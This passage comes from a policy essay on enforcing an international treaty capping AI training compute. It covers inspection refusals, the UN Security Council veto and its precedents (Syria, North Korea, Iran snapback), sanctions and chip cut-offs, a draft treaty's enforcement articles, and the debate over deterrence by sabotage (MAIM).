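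How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends on the kind of inspection B refused. Suppose the chance of guilt is 30 percent after one alarm, and 90 percent of cheating states would refuse any inspection. If 45 percent of honest states would also refuse full access to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 46 percent. If managed access protected those secrets and only 9 percent of honest states still refused, a refusal would raise it to 81 percent. Treating refusal as a breach is therefore much fairer when B could have accepted an inspection without exposing its secrets.

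The parties must also agree on who sees intelligence. The accusing state could use it to get an inspection, but the ruling should rest on evidence that the accused state can see and answer. In 1993 the IAEA showed its Board American satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea before demanding access to the sites. For more sensitive material, the accusing state could brief a few experts from neutral countries, who would say publicly whether it justified an inspection.

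This restriction would hamper A less in an AI dispute than it would have hampered the United States in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. Radars and antennas outside Russia could track a missile test, but Harack and colleagues point out that states can't reliably get detailed knowledge of one another's computations without cooperation.

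## What the Security Council veto blocks

A ruling that B has broken the agreement doesn't force B to stop, but the treaty body can take its finding to the UN Security Council, the only institution that can order every UN member to act on it. Whether it does depends on the UN Charter's rules and on whether any of the Council's five permanent members wants to protect B.

### The Charter's rules

Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that obligation priority over any other treaty. If the Council banned chip sales to a country, a government couldn't use a trade agreement to justify selling chips there.

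Once the Council has made a determination under Article 39, Article 41 lets it order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 lets it use armed force. The UN has no army, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to use force.

Article 27 exempts procedural decisions, such as what to discuss, from the veto, so any nine votes can pass them. On other decisions, a permanent member's abstention doesn't count as a veto in practice, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

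Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and one similar provision on regional bodies. Sanctions and force fall under Chapter VII, so B may vote against sanctions on itself. The great powers that drafted the Charter wanted this result because they would not join an organisation that could order action against them. Council members rarely apply the duty even under Chapter VI, since a state can deny that the matter is a "dispute". In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

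Limiting or abolishing the veto would require the consent of the five states that hold it. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the UN's members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Council. Article 109 sets the same condition for changes proposed by a special review conference. An amendment that took effect in 1965 enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15 but left the veto intact. France and the Soviet Union ratified it after voting against it in the General Assembly.

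An AI agreement can't remove the veto either. Its members could promise not to veto measures against a violator, but if one broke that promise, its veto would still count under the Charter. France and the United Kingdom have made a similar pledge about resolutions to stop mass atrocities, but China, Russia and the United States have not.

### Drafts that never reach a vote

According to UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024), permanent members had used the veto 320 times by April 2024. That count understates the veto's effect because diplomats negotiate drafts in private, and when a permanent member says it will vote no, the sponsors often weaken the text or drop it. Sanctions committees usually work by consensus, so a member can also block their decisions without a public vote.

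The General Assembly has tried to discourage vetoes. Its *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires a debate within 10 working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The states that cast the veto may speak first. The Assembly also invites the Council to send it a report at least 72 hours before the debate. The United Nations reported that France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors.

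In *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262*, the legal scholar and diplomat Pablo Arrocha Olabuenaga called the first such debate, in June 2022, a great step forward for accountability. A state that casts a veto can now expect to defend it before the whole UN membership. But the rule doesn't cancel the veto, and it doesn't apply to drafts that their sponsors withdrew. UN News counted 13 vetoes in the rule's first two years, or more than six a year, compared with an average of about four since 1946. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, so these figures don't show whether the rule deterred anyone.

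### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally on the Council, then agreed with the United States on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The Council unanimously made the plan binding and said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria didn't comply. But imposing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

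Chemical attacks continued. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could confirm that chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who used them. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify those responsible. By October 2017 the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including the April 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two. They reported directly to the Council, so the case needed no separate referral.

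Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the earlier attacks in February 2017. On 24 October, two days before the investigators delivered their report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. It cast two more vetoes in November, the second against a 30-day extension that 12 members supported, and the investigation ended. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that others collected. The criticism was fair, but by ending the investigation, Russia also prevented the investigators from gathering better evidence.

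The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then acted under their own treaty. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. They needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 71, and nobody had a veto. The OPCW's new investigation team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in its first report, in 2020, and for others later. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW. The members had restored the power to assign blame, but they couldn't impose sanctions that would bind Russia. Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

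### North Korea

The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, after the country refused the special inspection at Yongbyon, and again in February 2003, after it had expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither report led to sanctions, which China opposed, and in 2003 the Council adopted no resolution on the matter.

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council voted unanimously for sanctions, including an arms embargo and a freeze on assets linked to the weapons programmes. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to investigate evasion. By the end of 2017 it had also banned North Korean coal exports and capped the country's imports of refined oil. China and Russia voted for all these measures. The sanctions didn't stop the nuclear programme, so even a united Council couldn't secure compliance.

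That unity ended in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed further sanctions over missile tests. On 28 March 2024 Russia alone vetoed the renewal of the expert panel. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia argued that sanctions should not continue indefinitely and had asked for an end date. It also had a more immediate interest in ending the panel, which was investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

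The sanctions remained in force because they have no expiry date, but the panel needed a new vote every year. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish evidence that Russia would have tried to suppress. But its findings are easier for other governments to dismiss, because it consists of the United States and its partners, while the old panel had a Council mandate and included Chinese and Russian members.

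### Iran and the reversed veto

In February 2006 the IAEA's Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with China and Russia in favour. The Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with inspectors, then imposed sanctions when Iran didn't comply (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The first sanctions came that December, almost 11 months after the Board's vote.

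In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The negotiators solved this with a rule called snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, and the lifted sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

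The veto normally lets a single permanent member block sanctions, but under snapback a single permanent member could use it to prevent the Council from stopping them. The permanent five had to approve this arrangement in advance, and did so when the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback in 2020. Most Council members replied that the United States no longer had that right, and the sanctions stayed lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A draft to keep the sanctions relief in place failed on 19 September. A second draft, to extend the deal, failed a week later with 4 votes in favour and 9 against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Neither result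 depended on a veto, because both drafts fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass. The United Nations reported that its Secretariat recorded the return of the sanctions on 27 September.

Russia and China refused to recognise this. They argue that the European governments had no valid grounds for using snapback and that all UN measures ended when Resolution 2231 was scheduled to expire, on 18 October 2025. Telangana Today reported a further objection, that the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Iran repeated in a letter of 2 December 2026 that the resolution had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). The sanctions returned three weeks before the resolution's end date, so the expiry argument works only if snapback was invalid, and no court has ruled on whether it was.

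Most of the Council considers the sanctions legally in force, but the dispute has left the UN with few means to apply them. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing its Iran sanctions committee. They lost the vote 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and could not veto the result because the vote was procedural, Dawn reported. But the committee still had no chair by September and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia and China had also rejected all eight candidates for the committee's expert panel.

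On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of that panel, which had never had any members. Eleven states voted to keep it. In the General Assembly debate afterwards, Britain said the sanctions remained binding on every member (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the United States was by then seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions.

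The IAEA Board's new referral of Iran to the Council, earlier that September, was unlikely to lead to further sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Inspections in Iran have nearly stopped. In the quarter before the IAEA Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, they worked in the country almost daily. They now can't verify what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly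 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

### When the Council was able to act

In all three cases, the Council acted while no permanent member was protecting the accused state and stopped when one began to, though the accused state's conduct had not improved. Russia voted to punish North Korea in 2006 and shielded it in 2024, when it was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Iran has supplied Russia with attack drones for the same war. The United States has likewise used its veto many times to protect Israel from criticism. An agreement's drafters therefore can't treat the list of countries the Council can punish as fixed.

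The cases also show that a veto's effect depends on what happens if the Council does nothing. A veto ended the expert panel on North Korea, which needed renewal, but the sanctions stayed in place because they continue by default. Russia and China could not block snapback because the sanctions on Iran returned if the Council did not act. They could still keep the restored system short of staff and tell their own companies to ignore it.

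### If a small state breaks an AI agreement

Suppose state C, which is not a permanent member, secretly installs 29,000 H100s. These can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the cap in A and B's agreement, in 100 days. The treaty body discovers the chips on the first day and informs the Council.

If A and B both want to stop C and no other permanent member objects, the Council has ample legal power to act, even if C never joined the agreement. Under Article 40 it can first call on C to accept provisional measures, such as switching the chips off until inspectors arrive, without prejudging C's guilt. It can then ban exports of chips and cooling equipment to C, or order other states to stop renting computing power to it.

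The Council would have to decide that a training run threatens the peace, which it has never done. The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommends clarifying how AI could meet that test. The Council could save time later by stating, before any violation, which kinds of breach it would treat as a threat. Such a statement wouldn't bind members to vote for sanctions, but it would make it harder to claim that AI lay outside the Council's work. The Stimson Center points out that states are still divided over whether the Council has any role in governing AI.

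Speed would matter more than in the nuclear cases. If the Council took the five days it needed after North Korea's test, C would have finished 5 percent of its run. If it took the 11 months that passed between Iran's referral and the first sanctions, C could have finished three runs. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the chips would reach it in about a day, so even a five-day response would come too late to prevent the violation.

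A permanent member of the Council may also protect C. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from American companies, and China is building its own supply, so a state with 29,000 such chips probably has commercial ties to the United States or China. If a Chinese company were renting C's data centre, China might veto sanctions to protect the company or to hide its own part in the training run. The United States might do the same for an American company.

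A snapback clause could help if the permanent five accepted it when the agreement began. The Council would approve sanctions in advance, and they would apply to C after a finding of non-compliance unless the Council voted to stop them. The clause would need a stricter trigger than the one in the Iran nuclear deal. If A could trigger it after a single alarm, A might impose sanctions on a state that was probably innocent and then use its own veto to keep them in place. Requiring a finding by the agreement's elected board would be safer. The agreement should also specify who decides whether a state has used the clause properly, and what happens to sanctions still in force when the agreement expires.

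### If a permanent member breaks it

Now suppose B is China and trains a model above the cap. The United States could bring the matter to the Council, and nine votes would be enough to put it on the agenda. Inspectors could present their evidence in public. But China could veto any resolution that condemned or sanctioned it. It could also block its own suspension or expulsion from the UN, because Articles 5 and 6 require a Council recommendation.

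Going to the International Court of Justice first wouldn't avoid the veto. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winning state ask the Council to enforce the court's judgment, but the losing state can veto the request if it is a permanent member. The United States did so in October 1986, after losing the case Nicaragua had brought against it. The same options would be unavailable if the United States were the violator and China the accuser.

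The table assumes that nine members support each Council decision.

| Decision | C has no protector | A permanent member protects C | B is a permanent member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss the violation in the Council | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Recommend a settlement under Chapter VI | Possible | The protector can veto it | B should abstain, but may dispute this, and its allies can veto it |
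| Order sanctions or authorise force | Possible | The protector can veto it | B can veto it |
| Renew a UN expert panel | Possible | The protector can veto it | B can veto it |
| Apply sanctions approved in advance, with snapback | Possible | Possible, but the protector may ignore them | Only if B approved sanctions on itself in advance |
| Investigate under the AI agreement's own rules | Possible | Possible | Possible if those rules give B no veto, but B can refuse access |

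Snapback against a permanent member is legally conceivable, since the United States and China could each vote in advance for sanctions that would apply to either of them. Neither seems likely to do so, because both have firmly resisted snapback or outside control in other settings. And if Russia and China can disregard restored sanctions on Iran, China could even more easily disregard sanctions on itself.

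### The case for keeping the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that without it, the most powerful states would leave the UN. The history of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, offers some support for this argument. In February 1933, the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report rejecting Japan's claims in Manchuria, a Chinese region that Japan had occupied. Japan cast the only vote against the report but couldn't block it under the League's rules. The next month, Japan announced its withdrawal from the League, and it kept Manchuria. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council, which hold the veto, has ever left the UN.

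The veto may also prevent enforcement from turning into a war between great powers. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so the Council could recommend military help for South Korea without a Soviet veto. By the end of the year, American-led forces under the UN flag were fighting China, which had intervened as they approached its border. The vote alone didn't cause that, but the war showed how an operation approved by the Council could draw in a major power that opposed it. If the Council authorised force against China over a data centre today, the states carrying it out would be attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

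However, the veto only withholds the Council's permission, and states have often used force without that permission. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, a few days after Russia vetoed a new investigation. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 without seeking the Council's approval, the day after the IAEA found Iran non-compliant. Fear of nuclear retaliation probably does more than the veto to keep states from attacking China or Russia.

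The attacks on Iran also damaged verification. In November 2026 Iran argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A state that expects inspectors' findings to lead to air strikes has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, even if it is hiding nothing. States might accept inspections more readily if they had a credible promise that force would need the Council's approval, but the veto alone can't provide that promise.

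Preventing war is a good reason to let a permanent member block military action against itself, but a much weaker reason to let Russia end a panel that only wrote reports about North Korea. The United States and China would almost certainly insist on a veto over penalties in an AI agreement. The drafters could accept that veto and still protect inspections and published findings by giving the inspectors a permanent mandate and a budget that neither country could end by refusing to renew it.

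## Responding without the Security Council

A permanent member can veto any Security Council penalty against it, so if it breaks the agreement, other governments have to penalise it themselves. They can stop trading with it, suspend their own commitments to it or try to disable its data centres. Before it decides whether to cheat, the permanent member will estimate how likely these responses are and how much they would harm it.

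### Whether cheating pays

In the simplest model, the agreement deters B when:

chance of a response × loss it causes > gain from cheating

Suppose monitoring has an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation, the authorised body then has a 70 percent chance of ruling against B, and other governments have a 30 percent chance of acting on the ruling. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 17 percent, so the loss must be about six times the gain to deter B. If B valued a forbidden model at $10 billion, the response would have to cost it about $60 billion.

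The percentages are invented, but they show which improvement would help most. Perfect detection would lower the necessary loss to $48 billion, while doubling the chance that governments act would lower it to $30 billion. Once monitoring is fairly good, a credible commitment to act helps more than additional sensors.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. If B faces a 5 percent chance of the same penalty even when it complies, cheating raises its risk by only 12 percentage points, so the penalty must cost B about $85 billion to deter it.

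A government may also want the model for reasons other than money. If B's leaders thought it would win a war or keep them in power, no realistic trade penalty would outweigh that gain. A would then have to stop the project directly.

### When the response comes too late

Suppose B starts a 100-day run on 29,000 H100s, A's sensors raise an alarm on day 20, and the ruling takes another 30 days. B is then halfway through, and sanctions that take two more months to organise would take effect after B had finished training the model.

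A great power could move much faster by using its declared chips. With a million H100s, B would reach 10^26 FLOP in three days and 10^24 in 42 minutes. No coalition could agree on a response in that time. B could also copy the finished model, so handing over the file afterwards would do little to prove that B no longer had it.

A late penalty can still deter B if B expects it to last. Sanctions that cost B $15 billion a year would cost it $60 billion over four years, but B may doubt that a coalition would hold together that long. Taking away chips would also reduce how widely B could use the finished model.

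| Response | Speed | Cost to the states responding | Legality | Force against a great power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend treaty benefits | Days, if the agreement allows it | Low | Clear if agreed in advance | Weak |
| Match the violation | Days to months | The limit no longer protects them | Allowed after a serious breach | Strong if they have enough compute |
| Other countermeasures | Days to weeks | Moderate | Lawful if peaceful and proportionate | Moderate |
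| Withdraw | Usually 3 to 12 months | Loss of inspection rights | Clear if they give notice | Weak |
| Cut off chips and equipment | Weeks to begin, years for the full effect | High for suppliers | Usually defensible | Strong until the target makes its own |
| Limit trade with non-members | Immediate if already in force | Low for a large membership | Open to challenge under trade rules | Weak |
| General Assembly recommendation | Days | Low | Clear, but not binding | Mainly political |
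| Automatic penalty | Days after a ruling | A deposit of their own | Clear if agreed in advance | Depends on what the target deposited |
| Sabotage | Hours to months | Risk of war | Usually unlawful | Strong, but dangerous |

### Suspending, matching and leaving

The easiest response is to stop giving B what the agreement promised it, such as new chips or access to other members' models. This could hurt a small country badly. The United States and China would lose much less, because they can supply most of these things themselves.

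A could also suspend its own obligations. Under the law of treaties, a serious breach by one side lets the other suspend or end a two-party treaty. If the treaty has many members, any of them can suspend its own obligations when another's serious breach radically changes the position of all, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally requires three months' notice, almost as long as B's training run, except in cases of special urgency. Drafters can write a shorter notice period into the agreement.

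Countermeasures go further. They would normally break a duty A owes to B, as freezing B's state assets might, but become lawful as a response to B's own breach. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions. A must call on B to comply, keep the measures proportionate and, where possible, reversible, avoid using force, and end the measures once B complies. A doesn't need a ruling first, but if it is wrong about the breach, A has itself broken the law. The commission left open how far states that haven't been injured may join in, so an AI agreement should state that a serious breach injures every member.

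In 2023 the United States took countermeasures against Russia for suspending its participation in New START. The United States withheld data about American missiles and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. These steps were quick and easy, but Russia didn't resume inspections before the treaty expired. Russia had already given up inspecting American sites, so it lost little when the United States refused those inspections.

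Matching the violation threatens B with a greater loss. Suppose A discovers B's 100-day run on day 60 and starts its own with three times as many chips. A's run would take 33 days and finish on day 93, a week before B's, so B would have broken the agreement without gaining a lead. A would finish two months behind B if it had only as many chips.

A's threat to answer B's forbidden model with one of its own works best if A and B accepted the cap because they feared each other. If they accepted it because they feared the technology, a second forbidden model would only add to the danger, and B might doubt that A would build one.

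Withdrawal permanently frees A from the treaty's limits but also ends its right to inspect B. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it gained the right to build missiles like the one it accused Russia of deploying, while Russia kept its own. Withdrawal can therefore limit the damage after other responses have failed, but it is a poor way to bring B back into compliance.

### Cutting off chips and equipment

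In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken a settlement over illegal exports. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. By July the US government had lifted the ban, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and place another $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the rules again.

A longer cut-off had a more mixed result. In 2020, American rules stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent the following year, but in 2023 it launched a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The cut-off severely damaged Huawei for about three years, but it also gave the company a strong reason to find another supplier.

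China can also retaliate in ways that ZTE couldn't. In late September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered with broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By mid-November both governments had suspended these measures for a year. Any country that restricted chips as a penalty would have to withstand similar retaliation.

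A cut-off stops B from adding chips but doesn't disable the ones it already has. If B held a million H100s and lost 10 percent of them a year to breakdowns, it would still have enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP more than 30 years later. If A also started with a million and doubled its stock every year, B's share of their combined total would fall from half to 17 percent in two years. That could be a heavy penalty, but it would come too late to stop the run that prompted the cut-off.

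Cutting off manufacturing equipment takes longer to work but has more lasting effects. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could halt all production of advanced AI chips if they had to, because so few factories and suppliers exist. They also think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today, though it would become easier to build if less advanced chips were enough to break the agreement. But a cut-off faces large legal and commercial obstacles. After Washington restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands took nine to eleven months to bring similar rules into force, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up.

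Suppliers would therefore need to agree on their response before any violation. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because TSMC is indispensable but Taiwan isn't a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest a special arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States.

The threat of a chip cut-off is also uneven. The United States could organise one against China, but if the United States broke the agreement, Taiwan would have to punish the country it relies on for military support. The threat against China also weakens as Chinese factories improve. For example, if losing foreign chips would cost China $60 billion now, the same cut-off might cost only about $20 billion once its own factories could replace two thirds of them.

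### Trade rules for countries outside the agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. Members later restricted trade with non-members in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

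By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. Its trade rules contributed by removing the advantage that a country might have gained by staying out and selling to everyone else. Countries also joined because the protocol created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, and because industry found substitutes.

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues applies the same idea to AI. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. The commentary adds that members could stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models online. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and then leave.

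Such rules would put strong pressure on a country that imports its chips but little on China or the United States, since a coalition without either would lose a large part of the market or the supply. The rules also apply only to non-members, so members could use them against B only if the agreement treated a member found in serious breach as a non-member for trade until it complied.

### A recommendation from the General Assembly

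The General Assembly can take up a matter even after a veto in the Security Council. Under its Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the Assembly can recommend collective measures when the Council fails to act on a threat to the peace because its five permanent members disagree. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, which should meet within 24 hours.

The procedure can be quick. Russia vetoed the Council's draft resolution on Ukraine on 25 February 2022, and two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia ignored the demand.

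The Assembly has also recommended economic measures against a great power. In May 1951, while Chinese troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, it recommended that states stop shipping arms, oil and other strategic goods to China. The recommendation was not binding, and the war lasted another two years.

If B broke an AI agreement, the Assembly could recommend a chip embargo within about a week. Its recommendation would help hesitant governments join and make it harder for B to present the embargo as an American or Chinese scheme. But countries that voted against it could keep trading. After Western governments restricted their purchases of Russian oil in 2022, China and India bought more of it at a discount. A coalition needs the countries that make the chips far more than it needs a large majority in the Assembly.

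### Penalties that start by themselves

An agreement can raise the chance of action by having penalties start automatically after a ruling unless members vote to stop them. The Iran deal's snapback rule did this for UN sanctions, but members of an AI agreement could attach a similar rule to their own penalties. If the rule raised the chance of action from 30 to 90 percent, the overall chance of a response would rise to about 50 percent. The loss needed to deter B from taking a $10 billion gain would then fall from about $60 billion to $20 billion.

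The World Trade Organization has used a rule of this kind since 1995. Its members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and from December 2019 there were too few to hear cases. A country that lost could then keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear. To prevent this, an AI agreement should let its judges or board members stay in office until someone replaces them.

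The penalty also needs to be something B can't take back. A and B could each deposit $20 billion with a neutral country, which would release part of the violator's deposit to the other side after each ruling. Paying in instalments would leave B with something to lose after its first violation. Scher and colleagues mention a hardware version, in which states would keep important AI infrastructure in other countries, where it could be confiscated if they left the agreement.

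Whichever side was about to lose would put intense pressure on the host. A wrong ruling would also do damage quickly, so the automatic part should be reversible, for example by freezing the money for some months before paying it out.

### What the draft treaty does about a violation

The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how these responses might fit together. They published it in November 2025 as an illustration and accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

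Article III gives the daily work to a Coalition Technical Body, with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, appoints the technical body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and can end the appointment at any time. Council members pay the budget, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The council itself acts only by consensus. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the council agrees, without the consent of members outside the council.

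Article X lets any member request a challenge inspection. If the council approves the request, the inspected state has 24 hours to give access. A state can face at most 20 such inspections a year. Approval requires consensus, so in a dispute between the two founding members, A and B, B could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns, to use in their own intelligence work, so A would still see B's declarations and monitoring data.

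Under Article XI, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer isn't satisfactory, the complaining state can take the matter to the council, which can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These deadlines are much shorter than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but B can still block the final decision.

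Article XII of the draft avoids that veto. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any member can take Protective Actions by itself, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions should be a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

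Members also promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules. The council reviews each action afterwards, but because it needs consensus, A could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Under the draft, the veto would thus protect the attacker instead of the state attacked. A and B would each have to trust the other's judgement about what counts as credible evidence.

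The legal basis is weak too. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". It is hard to call a training run an armed attack. One could argue that members consented to the attacks by joining, but lawyers dispute whether a state can give such consent years in advance and then be unable to withdraw it. Non-members, whom Article XII also covers, wouldn't have consented.

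Article XV lets a member leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must transfer its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place the council approves, or destroy them. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. A state that plans to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up the chips it needs, so the article mainly helps other members recognise such a state early.

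The same article makes withdrawal useless as a response. If B cheated and A wanted to leave to catch up, A would have to wait a year and surrender its own chips. A would instead have to suspend its obligations under general treaty law or use Article XII. A real agreement should give the injured side a faster way out that lets it keep its hardware.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on sabotage first and adding rules later. Under this scheme, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, without needing a ruling from an international body. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack the power supply, and finally launch missiles at the data centre.

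To make this less chaotic, they propose that rivals discuss which activities would provoke an attack, agree on a series of escalating responses, and build data centres away from cities. They also propose transparency measures to help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage works only if a project's security is strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough for rival states to see its progress and sabotage it. Better protection against thieves could therefore undermine the deterrent.

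Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised a more basic objection. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote and answer, they argue that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. It might as well try. If G is the value of success, C the cost of the attempt and q the chance that sabotage stops it, trying pays when:

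(1 − q) × G > C

If success is worth $10 billion to B and the attempt costs $1 billion, A's sabotage must succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter B. The more B values superintelligence, the closer that rate must be to 100 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if B keeps going. B would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument for sabotage as a way to delay a project, but a weaker one for deterrence, because B would still be racing.

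Critics also fear that sabotage would lead to war. Destroying a data centre would be a dramatic step in peacetime, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past acts of sabotage mostly took place during wars. Jason Ross Arnold writes in the AI Frontiers essay on observability that if each side expects to be attacked when it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to strike first. Spying adds to the tension, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it too.

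Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race for superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but still counts that risk as a substantial disadvantage of deterrence. It expects any such arrangement to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim it would last. They want sabotage to keep the situation stable for some years while states build something easier to verify.

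The disagreement is then about whether A would see the violation in time. The clearest red line in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, has argued that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary.

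They also argue that a red line needn't be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring military retaliation, yet no rival has taken the grid down. But a blackout is obvious, while automated research happens inside a company and may look like ordinary use of its chips. A vague line is much riskier when the two sides can't agree whether someone has crossed it. If an innocent project were attacked, B would also learn that compliance offered no protection.

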